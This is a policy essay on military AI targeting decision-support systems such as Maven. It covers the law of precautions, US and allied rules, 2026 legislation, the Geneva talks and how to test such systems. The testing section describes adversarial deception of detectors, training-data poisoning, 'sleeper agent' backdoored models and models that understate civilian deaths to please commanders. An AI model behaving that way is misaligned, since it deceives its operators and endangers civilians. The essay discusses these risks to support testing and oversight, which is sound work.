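Under Article 52 of the Protocol, a building is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A barracks that became a school ten years ago meets neither condition, even if a database still lists it as a barracks. In case of doubt, planners must presume that a school, a house, a place of worship or a person is civilian. The Pentagon long denied that such a presumption was binding, but it wrote a similar one into its Law of War Manual in 2023.

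Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes staff officers as well as the commander who signs. They have to:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is military
- choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least keep it to a minimum
- refrain from a disproportionate attack
- cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military
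- where several targets offer a similar advantage, pick the one that endangers civilians least

Much of this is vetting and validation under another name. A military that hands either step to software still owes the duty.

The word "feasible" allows for very different amounts of checking. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it took "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances, military and humanitarian. A crew facing a launcher that is about to fire has perhaps a minute to check it, while a planner looking at a naval base may have months. It is less clear how the standard applies when checking was impractical because the government had cut the staff who do it. A commander might fairly cite the shortage as a reason for not checking, but that defence seems much weaker coming from the government that caused it.

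### What a reasonable commander could have known

Courts judge commanders on what they could have known at the time. After the Second World War, a Nuremberg tribunal acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he honestly, though wrongly, believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. In the Galić case in 2003, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia stated the modern test for proportionality, which is whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected excessive civilian casualties. A commander who ignores readily available information fails that test.

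A committee advising the same tribunal's prosecutor had looked at the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It thought commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. But it advised against charging the aircrew, because others had given them the wrong target, and against charging senior leaders, because another agency had supplied the wrong information. On this reasoning, an organisation can make a fatal mistake without anyone in it committing a crime.

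The state may still be liable. In June 1998 Eritrean aircraft sent to bomb the airport at Mekele in Ethiopia hit a neighbourhood with a school in it, killing more than 50 civilians. An arbitration commission held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions, although it did not find that Eritrea had aimed at civilians.

At Minab, one of these two kinds of responsibility could exist without the other. A commander in 2026 could hardly have found the correction that an analyst reportedly made in 2019, so a court might not blame the commander for missing it. But the government that launched the missile already had the correction, and the staff could have ordered a satellite image. If senior commanders also went ahead despite warnings about old intelligence, as CNN reported, their decision is much harder to call reasonable.

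### A nomination that nobody can inspect

A commander might receive a file on a two-storey building. The file lists an address, the label "weapons store", a score of 87 percent and an estimate of three civilians inside. The software gives no reasons for the score, and it drew on far more reports than the commander could read.

The law allows commanders to rely on their staff and methods, rather than meet an informant or translate an intercept themselves, only where that reliance is reasonable. It might be more reasonable to trust a well-tested program than a frightened informant.

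However, the commander has a duty to verify the target. If the file is the only evidence, the commander knows how the software classified the building but has not verified that anyone stores weapons there.

Whether a commander can reasonably rely on the system depends largely on what they know about it. A commander who knows that it was right about 98 of the last 100 similar buildings in the same city, judged on separate evidence, has a decent reason to rely on it. Knowing only the score is not enough, since 87 percent may not be the chance that the label is correct. No treaty sets a maximum error rate, but it is hard to see how a reasonable commander could attack ordinary-looking houses knowing that one in three was probably the wrong one, as in the worked example, when a new photograph would remove most of the mistakes.

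The estimate of three civilians has the same weakness. Apart from Dorsey's concern that numbers distort the weighing of lives, the commander has to know what the estimate is based on. If it comes from phone use across the whole neighbourhood, as the New York Times reported of strikes in Gaza, it is very weak evidence of how many civilians are in this house.

If a weapons store will still be there tomorrow, the commander can ask when someone last looked at it, order an image, or send the file back. All of these are feasible, so the law probably requires at least one of them. An attack on a launcher about to fire may be lawful on much weaker evidence.

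The duty to take feasible precautions can also favour using software. If an army has a tool that reliably finds civilians whom people miss, not using it could breach that duty.

### Does the software need a weapons review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review every new "weapon, means or method of warfare" and determine whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. States do this while they are developing or buying the weapon, so the review is the earliest legal check before its release. The United States has no treaty duty to carry out such reviews but has done so under its own policy since the 1970s.

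Lawyers disagree about whether the duty to review extends to software that only makes recommendations. Those who think it does argue that "means or method" must cover something beyond "weapon". Klaudia Klonowska, a legal scholar, argued in a 2022 article on Article 36 that the review can cover decision support systems. It would be odd to review a new rifle but exempt a program that largely determines which houses an air force bombs. A review before purchase could also establish whether users will be able to see the evidence behind a nomination. Later training will not help much if the design prevents this.

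Those who disagree reply that a nomination harms nobody until people act on it, and Article 57 already governs what those people do. They add that maps, radios and spreadsheets also help armies choose targets, so a duty to review everything that informs an attack would have no obvious limit. The legal test also fits badly, because lawyers can ask whether a weapon is impossible to aim, but a careful reader could use almost any list of suggestions lawfully.

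Software also changes, as Maven's does every 90 days during the army's exercises. Reviewing every update would be slow, but a review of the original version soon stops applying to the software in use.

A state could avoid having to review maps and radios by limiting reviews to software that nominates or ranks targets or estimates civilian harm. The legal test's poor fit is a more serious problem, because a program that is safe with twenty trained reviewers may be dangerous with two. Lawyers would have to review the staff and procedures along with the code.

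Governments can conduct legal reviews of decision support systems without agreeing on what Article 36 means. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, suggests legal reviews for military AI, including decision support systems. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but it is not binding, and each state decides what a review involves.

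### The American directive and its gap

The best-known American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (*DoDD 3000.09*, 2023), first issued in 2012. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and to undergo realistic testing. The directive determines which weapons need an extra review by senior officials but doesn't ban any, although Lawfare describes a widespread misperception, inside the Pentagon as well as outside, that it bans some kinds.

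The directive uses the usual definition of autonomous weapons. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator selects the target, though the weapon may find and rank candidates. The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", so it does not cover Maven, which makes recommendations but does not launch weapons itself.

The directive normally requires senior officials to review a drone that attacks whatever its truck detector finds. It requires no review if the same detector is used in a program that lists trucks for an analyst, even if the analyst approves every truck on the list.

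The drafters excluded decision support for a sensible reason. They wanted to prevent weapons from attacking things nobody had meant them to attack, so they wrote about the narrow loop. The law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's general AI principles still apply to decision support, but none of them requires the senior review that is compulsory for an autonomous weapon.

Even the directive's main phrase is vague. A Pentagon official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The text does not require that, since it allows weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need updating because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

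### Faster adoption in 2026

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the Pentagon's AI strategy, which calls for an "AI-first" fighting force. On 9 January he ordered a policy requiring companies to make their models available to the military for "any lawful use", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The dispute with Anthropic followed. Under such a policy, a company could not forbid by contract a use that the law permits, so more depends on what the law requires and on who checks that the military complies.

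President Trump ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to make the revision and required a review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and the 2023 text is still the best public guide to the policy.

The memorandum calls on agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires testing, reliable and controllable systems, and commanders who remain accountable. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and correct it, but does not mention human judgement over the use of force. A planner could satisfy the definition by watching Maven's performance figures without examining any targets.

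It also replaced a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and the guidance issued under it. That guidance had directly addressed decision support, barring agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing in the intended environment and oversight by trained people. It also barred intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless they carried a sufficient warning. The new memorandum ordered a replacement policy within 90 days and a classified annex, so similar limits may exist out of public view.

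A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the revision. He asked how it would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems", and which civilian-harm staff were responsible for dealing with such systems. These were good questions because Gallego treated a bad recommendation as a danger in its own right. He wanted answers by 26 June, but NOTUS found that he had received none in the first week.

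### What Congress has proposed

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual National Defense Authorization Act. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons but would write a requirement for human judgement into law. Systems would have to allow supervision and intervention, and keep records of "target selection data and logic". The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses. Much of this came from a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. Senator Mark Kelly contributed a provision to keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

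One sentence in the draft covers more of the targeting process than Directive 3000.09 does. According to NOTUS, it would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Planning includes target development, so this could cover Maven. But the draft does not explain what would count as such judgement, and a twenty-second look at a name might be enough. The requirement to keep records could matter more. If it applied to target nominations, an investigator could find out which reports the software had discarded and what the approving officer saw.

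Even for nuclear weapons, the committee's draft is stricter about the final decision to use them than about the steps before it. It would prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed prohibiting the latter in a separate bill.

In the House, Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. The bill's main requirement, as quoted in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, is that intentionally lethal uses of autonomous or AI-enabled weapons have "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". The "or" means approval alone would be enough. The bill would exempt missile defence.

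The bill's other requirement is more useful. For five years after the bill became law, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source. This comes close to an independent check and would not be impossibly slow. If each check took half an hour, as in the worked example, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours of work, which 42 people could do in one twelve-hour shift. That is a large staff for a Maven exercise, but very small compared with the targeting staff of 2003.

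A source that doesn't use AI can contain the same error as the software. The outdated American database was not AI, so a commander who checked the Minab compound against it could have obeyed the rule and still hit the school. The rule may not have applied at all, since people had put the compound in the database years earlier and it may not have counted as an AI-generated target. A better rule would require evidence that the system had not used and that was recent enough to show what the place is now. For most strikes, a new photograph could meet this requirement, whether or not software had helped to label it.

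At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to put robust limits in the defence bill.

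None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. The House had passed its own version of the defence bill, and negotiators were reconciling it with the Senate committee's. Anadolu's *US lawmakers set to drop controversial Israel defense integration plan* reported on 9 December that negotiators were still deciding what to leave out. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a deal between the two chambers. Both chambers would still have to pass the result and the president would have to sign it.

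### Britain and NATO

Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. "Involvement" is a looser term than "control", and the requirement covers only weapons. But JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 rulebook for dependable AI, covers AI throughout defence, including software that only advises. It makes named people responsible for each system and requires them to assess its ethical risks. On paper, at least, Britain therefore doesn't separate weapons from everything else as sharply as the United States does.

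Britain is also a party to Additional Protocol I, so the argument over Article 36 affects it. If the duty covers decision support, the British military has to review the targeting software it is developing with Palantir, while the American military could buy the same product without any treaty duty to review it.

NATO adopted six principles for AI in 2021: lawfulness, accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They apply to decision support as well as weapons. A commander with an unexplained score would need traceability most, since it should allow someone to follow a nomination back to its sources. But the principles are political commitments and do not specify how much tracing is enough. The allies' legal duties also differ. The United States and Turkey are not parties to Additional Protocol I, so one NATO headquarters can send the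 same nomination to air forces bound by different treaties.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", on which Davidovic bases her argument, comes from a draft by the convention's expert group. It is a compromise between the many states that wanted "meaningful human control" and the United States, which has long preferred "judgment" because a commander can exercise it before launch without controlling the weapon afterwards. Drafts linked the phrase to limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an attack.

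The draft covers weapons that identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. Neither that definition nor Directive 3000.09 covers software that passes its selection to a person. A state could therefore accept the whole draft and still run a system like Lavender, with a person approving each target in twenty seconds.

The UN secretary-general had called for a binding treaty by 2026. The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on the 21st without agreeing to negotiate one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night in detail. He favours a treaty and his account is partisan, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attribute the weak outcome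 to American and Russian opposition.

A clear majority of states had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision, and the majority made repeated concessions. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still included the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed. States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it should contain or whether it would be binding.

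### Who should discuss decision support?

Other forums do cover software that only makes recommendations. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, in The Hague in 2023, produced a general call to action. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, 61 states endorsed a "blueprint" that treats decision support as part of military AI and asks for appropriate human involvement. China did not endorse it. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China signed. These texts are voluntary, and support for them among the most important military powers has been declining.

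The UN General Assembly has two tracks on military AI. One produces yearly resolutions on autonomous weapons, and in late 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against that year's text. The other, which covers decision support, began in December 2024 with resolution 79/239. That resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, and asked the secretary-general to collect states' views on uses other than autonomous weapons. Resolutions need only a majority and do not bind states, but they can prepare the way for a treaty.

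Blanchard and Bruun, the SIPRI researchers who compared the two kinds of system, ask whether decision support needs its own intergovernmental process. A separate process could deal with what matters most for nominations, such as old records, reviewers' time and evidence the software did not use. Diplomats working on weapons have little reason to discuss these. But the boundary between the two kinds of system is not always clear, as the Patriot's manual and automatic modes show, and small countries have few experts to send to another set of meetings.

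Adding decision support to the Geneva talks now would probably be a mistake. It would give states that want delay another definition to argue about, in a forum where a single state can block agreement. The General Assembly's second track already covers decision support, and a majority there could agree on guidelines without Russian or American consent. Those guidelines would have less effect if the countries that use the software most did not support them.

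### Why some states resist new rules

The United States and Russia have both argued that existing law is enough. This position shaped the draft text in Geneva, which Løvold reports would at one stage mainly have "clarified" or "codified" current law, with new rules only "where necessary". Russia's delegates reportedly also said that they had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind, which explains delay more than it supports their legal position.

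Another reason is that nobody agrees on what to regulate. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* attributes much of the confusion to a lack of technical knowledge. It points out that many existing weapons, such as a system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells, fit several of the Pentagon's definitions depending on their mode. It also quotes Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former fighter pilot, who complains of "emotional rhetoric" in the debate. Such hard cases are a better reason to draft rules carefully than to have none, since a duty to check how old a target record is does not depend on how autonomy is defined.

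Governments also fear that rules will become outdated or help their rivals. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a new AI policy can be out of date six months later, and that legislators have to consider what adversaries are doing. The White House also argues that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians", so a ban might lead to more deaths. That would be a reason not to ban a tool shown to spare civilians, but nobody has yet produced figures showing that any tool does, and a rule about checking target nominations would not ban anything.

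The claim that existing law is enough is partly right. If the reports about Minab are accurate, the people who planned the strike already had a duty to verify the target, to presume that a school was civilian and to take feasible precautions. Another general duty would not have helped them find the playground, but a rule requiring a recent image of every fixed target before it goes forward might have. An army can adopt such a rule by order, without a new treaty or legislation.

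## What must be tested before such a system is used?

A commander can reasonably rely on targeting software only if somebody has measured how often it is wrong in conditions like those the commander faces. Militaries call this test and evaluation, and it covers how both the system and the people using it perform, before and during use. Testing such software is harder than testing a rifle, which is fairly simple because testers can see where the bullets land. If the software labels a house a weapons store, testers have to find out what was really in the house.

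Testers can examine the model alone, a person working with it, or the whole chain from the sensor to the approval. A system can do well at one of these levels and badly at the next.

| Level | Main measures | What a good result leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | Precision, missed targets, false alarms, calibration | Whether people will catch the remaining errors |
| A person with the system | Errors caught, correct nominations rejected, time per decision | Whether the records behind the nominations are right |
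| The whole chain | Wrong targets approved, lawful targets lost, total time, age of the evidence | How the chain will perform elsewhere, or against an enemy who adapts |

### The model alone

Testers give the model images or reports for which they already know the right answers, then count its mistakes. The simplest summary is accuracy, the percentage of its answers that are correct. Accuracy can be very misleading when most candidates are not targets. In the worked example with 10,000 candidates, the system nominated 900 lawful targets and correctly ignored 8,550 other candidates. That makes it 94.5 percent accurate, even though a third of its nominations were wrong. A program that never nominated anything would have been 90 percent accurate.

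The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the main American rules for testing military AI in realistic conditions. It requires test plans to include accuracy, precision and recall (the share of real targets that the system finds). The system in the example missed 100 of the 1,000 lawful targets, so its recall was 90 percent. Testers should also report the share of non-targets that the system flags, because precision changes with the number of lawful targets in an area.

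A low average error rate can hide the worst mistakes. Suppose a test uses 2,000 images, of which 20 show clinics, and the model mistakes ten of the clinics for military buildings. If it gets everything else right, its error rate is 0.5 percent, even though it has misidentified half the clinics.

A system is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. If it gives 200 buildings a score of about 90 percent, about 180 of those labels should be correct. If only 140 are, the system is overconfident, and a commander should read "90 percent" as 70. Testers can check calibration by grouping nominations with similar scores and calculating what share of each group was correct. They have to repeat the check in each new place, because scores that are reliable where targets are common will be too high where targets are rare.

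A model may also do well only because the test data resemble its training data. To prevent this, the manual requires an independent set of test data that testers never share with the developers. The set must represent real operations and include kinds of input that were not in the training data.

The public figures on Maven's accuracy fall well short of this standard. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a report that the first detector, a week into combat trials in the Middle East, was about 80 percent accurate at identifying people, vehicles and types of building. Pentagon data published in 2024 put Maven's overall accuracy at about 60 percent. The two tests may have used different images and counted different things, so the lower figure doesn't show that the software got worse. Without the rate of false alarms, neither figure shows how many nominations would be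 wrong. Both are also too old to describe the current system, which includes language models.

### A person with the system

At this level, testers give the nominations to people who would use the system at work. They measure the shares of wrong and correct nominations that these reviewers reject. They need both figures because a reviewer who rejects everything stops every error. They also measure how long each decision takes, because reviewers who do well with half an hour per folder may do badly with two minutes.

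At this level, the manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, and whether they notice and react when it behaves unexpectedly. Testers must also assess how effective the person and the machine are together.

The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) relies partly on surveys, which its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes as often the only way to evaluate operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. Surveys are reasonable for that purpose, but they are a poor way to find out whether reviewers catch errors, because a reviewer who missed an outdated record doesn't know there was anything to report.

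Reviewers can score well on a flawed test. If the testers take their answer key from the same database the system uses, and that database lists a school as a barracks, every reviewer who approves the school as a target will be marked correct.

### The whole chain

A test of the whole chain has to start with real objects on the ground. On a test range, for example, testers could park twenty trucks, load some with dummy weapons and others with furniture, and put decoys among them. They could also turn a barracks into a mock school but leave it listed as a barracks in one database. Drones would film the range, software would combine the reports, and analysts, lawyers and a commander would handle the target nominations as they normally do. Testers would then compare the approved targets with what they had placed on the range.

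Testers could count the wrong targets approved and the lawful targets lost, and measure the time from the first report to the approval. They could also trace each mistake to the step where it began and see who had a chance to catch it. To test how corrections spread, they could enter one in a single system, as an analyst reportedly did for the Minab compound in 2019, and record whether and when it reaches the people planning a strike.

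At Minab, a detector could have passed every test on images and the reviewers could have been good at judging the folders they received, but only a test that included the databases would have revealed the lost correction. Such a test might also have shown Central Command's staff that Maven did not flag outdated records, which some of them reportedly expected it to do.

A test range is still artificial, with little traffic, few people going about their day and no twenty-year-old databases full of forgotten entries. Simulation can add some of what is missing, and DOT&E considers it impossible to test every combat scenario live. But testers then also have to check the simulation against reality.

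### Why testing is hard

Testers often cannot learn the truth about a real target. After a strike, the best evidence about a building may be under the rubble, and usually nobody visits the buildings a commander decided to spare. Testers therefore learn the truth about only some cases, and these may not be typical.

Testers may use analysts' judgements as a substitute for known correct answers. If the analysts are right 90 percent of the time, software that is always right will seem to be wrong 10 percent of the time, while software that copies all of the analysts' judgements, including their errors, will get a perfect score. The reported check of Lavender may have had this weakness.

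Results from one theatre of war may not apply in another. A detector trained mainly on desert images can fail in a forest. Conditions also change within a theatre, as families flee, trees lose their leaves and fighters get new phones. Engineers call this "data drift", and the manual requires testers to help detect it early.

Enemies also try to deceive the software. An ordinary test measures how often it fails on ordinary cases, but an enemy will look for the rare cases where it fails and create more of them. If a paint pattern makes a detector mistake a rocket launcher for a bus, a failure that occurred once in a thousand test images could soon occur with every launcher. Fighters could also make an empty bus look like a launcher, which would be worse for civilians.

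Some attacks begin before the software is in use. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe adversaries corrupting the data a model learns from. They also warn of "sleeper agents", models tampered with so that they behave normally in testing but act against their operators when a particular trigger appears. Researchers have produced such models in experiments, and the hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures. Adding ordinary test cases will not reveal this behaviour unless one of them contains the trigger. Testers need people who deliberately attack the system, and access to its training data and development history.

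A language-model agent is harder to test because it may answer the same case differently each time. If an agent gets a case wrong one time in ten, a test that runs the case once will miss the problem 90 percent of the time. Running it ten times gives a 65 percent chance of seeing at least one error, and it takes 29 runs to reach 95 percent. Testers also have to give the agent the kind of memory it will have in use, since that can change its answers too.

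Rosen and Anderson-Samways also worry about models that give operators the answers they want, for instance by understating expected civilian deaths when a high estimate would hinder the mission. Testers could check for this by having a model estimate civilian deaths from a strike on the same building twice, once with a neutral request and once with a message that the commander is keen to strike. The two estimates should be the same.

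### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a system gives a wrong answer in 1 percent of cases. The chance that it gets one case right is 0.99, and the chance that it gets *n* independent cases right in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, or 0.99ⁿ. Testers usually want this chance to be no more than 5 percent, so that a system this bad would rarely get through by luck. The calculation is:

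n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

Testers need 299 cases to conclude with 95 percent confidence that a system's error rate is below 1 percent, and the system must make no errors in any of them. They can estimate the number of cases needed by dividing 3 by the error rate they want to rule out.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
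| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The test cases must match the error being measured. To show that fewer than 1 percent of nominations are wrong, testers need about 300 nominations already known to be right or wrong. To show that the system mistakes fewer than 1 percent of schools for military buildings, they need about 300 schools.

The cases also have to be independent, which is difficult when errors spread through shared databases. Suppose testers choose 30 compounds and examine ten buildings in each. If one old record covers a whole compound, the results for its buildings will tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation between results in the same compound is 0.5, the 300 buildings provide about as much information as 55 independent ones (300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). A test that found no errors would then rule out only error rates above about 5 percent.

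Each distinct environment needs its own test. If a military expects to use the system in cities, farmland and forest, by day and by night, in clear and bad weather, there are twelve combinations to test. Ruling out a 1 percent error rate in each takes about 3,600 cases in total, and ruling out 0.1 percent takes about 36,000. A single test of 300 cases drawn from all twelve combinations would need far fewer cases but could miss a serious weakness. If only ten of the 300 images showed a city in the rain, and the system generally got 10 percent of such images wrong, there would still be a 35 percent chance of seeing no errors among those ten.

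A good system can also fail a strict test. If the true error rate is 0.5 percent, well within the limit, the system has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 cases without an error. To make such a failure less likely, testers need a larger test that allows a few errors.

Even a 1 percent error rate may be too high for a system that works very fast. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and 5,000 afterwards. If 1 percent of 5,000 were wrong, reviewers would have 50 mistakes to find each day, compared with five at 0.1 percent.

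### A team test with planted errors

A military could run an exercise to measure how often a real targeting staff catches errors, which the experiments on automation bias cannot show. Testers would first collect cases where they know the right answer. These could be buildings in friendly territory that an inspector can visit, presented as if they were in enemy territory, or old cases from places that troops later reached.

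They would then plant errors of the kinds that have reportedly occurred in real operations or could easily occur:

- a barracks that became a school after the date of the record
- an intercepted call attached to the wrong truck
- a mistranslated word that makes a payment sound like a weapon
- a summary that leaves out "possibly"
- a clinic missing from the no-strike list

The testers would randomly divide staff of similar experience into two groups. One group would use the system, and the other would do the same cases in the same number of hours with ordinary tools. Without the comparison group, testers could not tell whether the software caused staff to miss an error or they would have missed it anyway. Both groups would receive any errors in the source records, but only the group using the system would be exposed to errors that only software makes, such as a bad summary. The fairest overall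 comparison is therefore how many wrong targets each group approves, how many lawful ones it finds, and how long it takes.

Such a test need not be very large. Suppose staff without the system catch 80 percent of the planted errors, and staff with it catch 60 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, each group needs about 80 planted errors, or four per person in a group of 20. If one folder in 20 contains an error, each person reviews 80 folders, which takes a little over 13 hours at ten minutes per folder. Forty people could do it in two days. Because one person's answers tend to be similar, testers might want twice as many cases.

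It is harder to decide how many errors to plant. People who find a mistake in every twentieth folder will probably become more suspicious than they would be at work. If only one folder in 100 contained an error, each person would have to review 400 folders to see four, which would take about 67 hours. This could be part of a two-week exercise, and the cost would still be small compared with the ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion on the system's main contract.

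If the group using the system approves fewer wrong targets than the group without it and finds as many lawful ones, that is good evidence for using the system, at least in similar conditions. If the group using it works three times as fast but catches fewer errors, commanders have to decide whether the speed justifies the missed errors, and they should see both the number and the percentage of wrong targets.

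### What the rules cover

Formal rules for testing military AI are recent. In 2023 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the US Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing systems that use AI. The manual, which applies to the whole Department of Defense, came out in December 2024. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* followed in February 2025, with guidance for testing a system while engineers are still building it.

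The manual is a good set of rules for a program that finds trucks in images. It requires tests of each model, the models combined, and the people using them. Testers must also consider the consequences of an error, run the system on false and poisoned data, and help monitor it once it is in use.

However, the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI until testing methods mature. Maven's detectors use supervised learning, but its language models are generative AI, so the manual does not apply to the functions that are newest and perhaps hardest to test. It does not cover language-model agents either.

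Other bodies are supposed to fill this gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the 2026 defence act provides for a team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. They want the Pentagon to pay for more testing in the meantime. In a June 2026 memorandum, the White House ordered intelligence and defence officials to submit standard testing methods within 120 days, by early October. Presidential advisers will review the methods first, and officials will publish them only "where appropriate", so outsiders may not learn which tests a system has to pass. The White House also called for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Such a range could be the right place to test a whole targeting chain.

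Britain's JSP 936 covers even software that only advises, and treats testing as work that continues throughout a system's life. It lets the people responsible for each system decide what counts as good enough. This makes sense for a rulebook that covers everything from payroll to missiles, but a targeting system needs a stated limit on wrong nominations.

### Who does the testing?

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to give lawmakers and the defense secretary an independent view of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the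 delivery of weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

POGO, a group that monitors government waste, reports in its fact sheet *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that the order also ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its expertise. That October, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, called the cuts "dangerous" in a letter to Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

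The best account of what followed is *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The test office had 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173, but each civilian position now covers almost four programmes instead of three.

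Staff told GAO that they had taken on programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons with undocumented shortcomings were now more likely to reach forces. They have an interest in a larger office, but the figures support at least their account of the workload. The cuts explain only part of the shorter list, because DOT&E also merged some entries.

The quality of testing has not clearly fallen so far. DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16 of the 26 evaluations it reported for the 2025 financial year, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. It describes these results as comparable to those of the previous nine years. But many of the tests it evaluated for 2025 took place before the cuts, so later reports will be better evidence of their effect.

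DOT&E's public list of programmes under its oversight, dated 30 September 2025, omits Maven. The office can oversee systems of this kind, since the list includes the Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node, an army ground station that turns sensor data into information for targeting. Maven may still have been tested, because the armed services have their own testers. The list also predates the Pentagon's decision to make Maven a program of record.

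That decision could bring more thorough testing. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes a March memo in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that the new status would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards". He wanted the change completed by the end of September. When he wrote the memo, commands had already used Maven in a war. The Pentagon declined to answer DefenseScoop's questions about the transition, citing operational security. It has good reason to hide which camouflage defeats its detectors, but it could publish how often reviewers catch planted errors without helping an enemy much.

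### Is there time to test during a war?

Senior American officials regard slow testing as a danger in itself. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, lists testing and certification in its AI strategy among the possible "blockers" to rapid use of AI. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not in statute, which could include parts of the testing manual. Hegseth has said that barriers in areas like testing are now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

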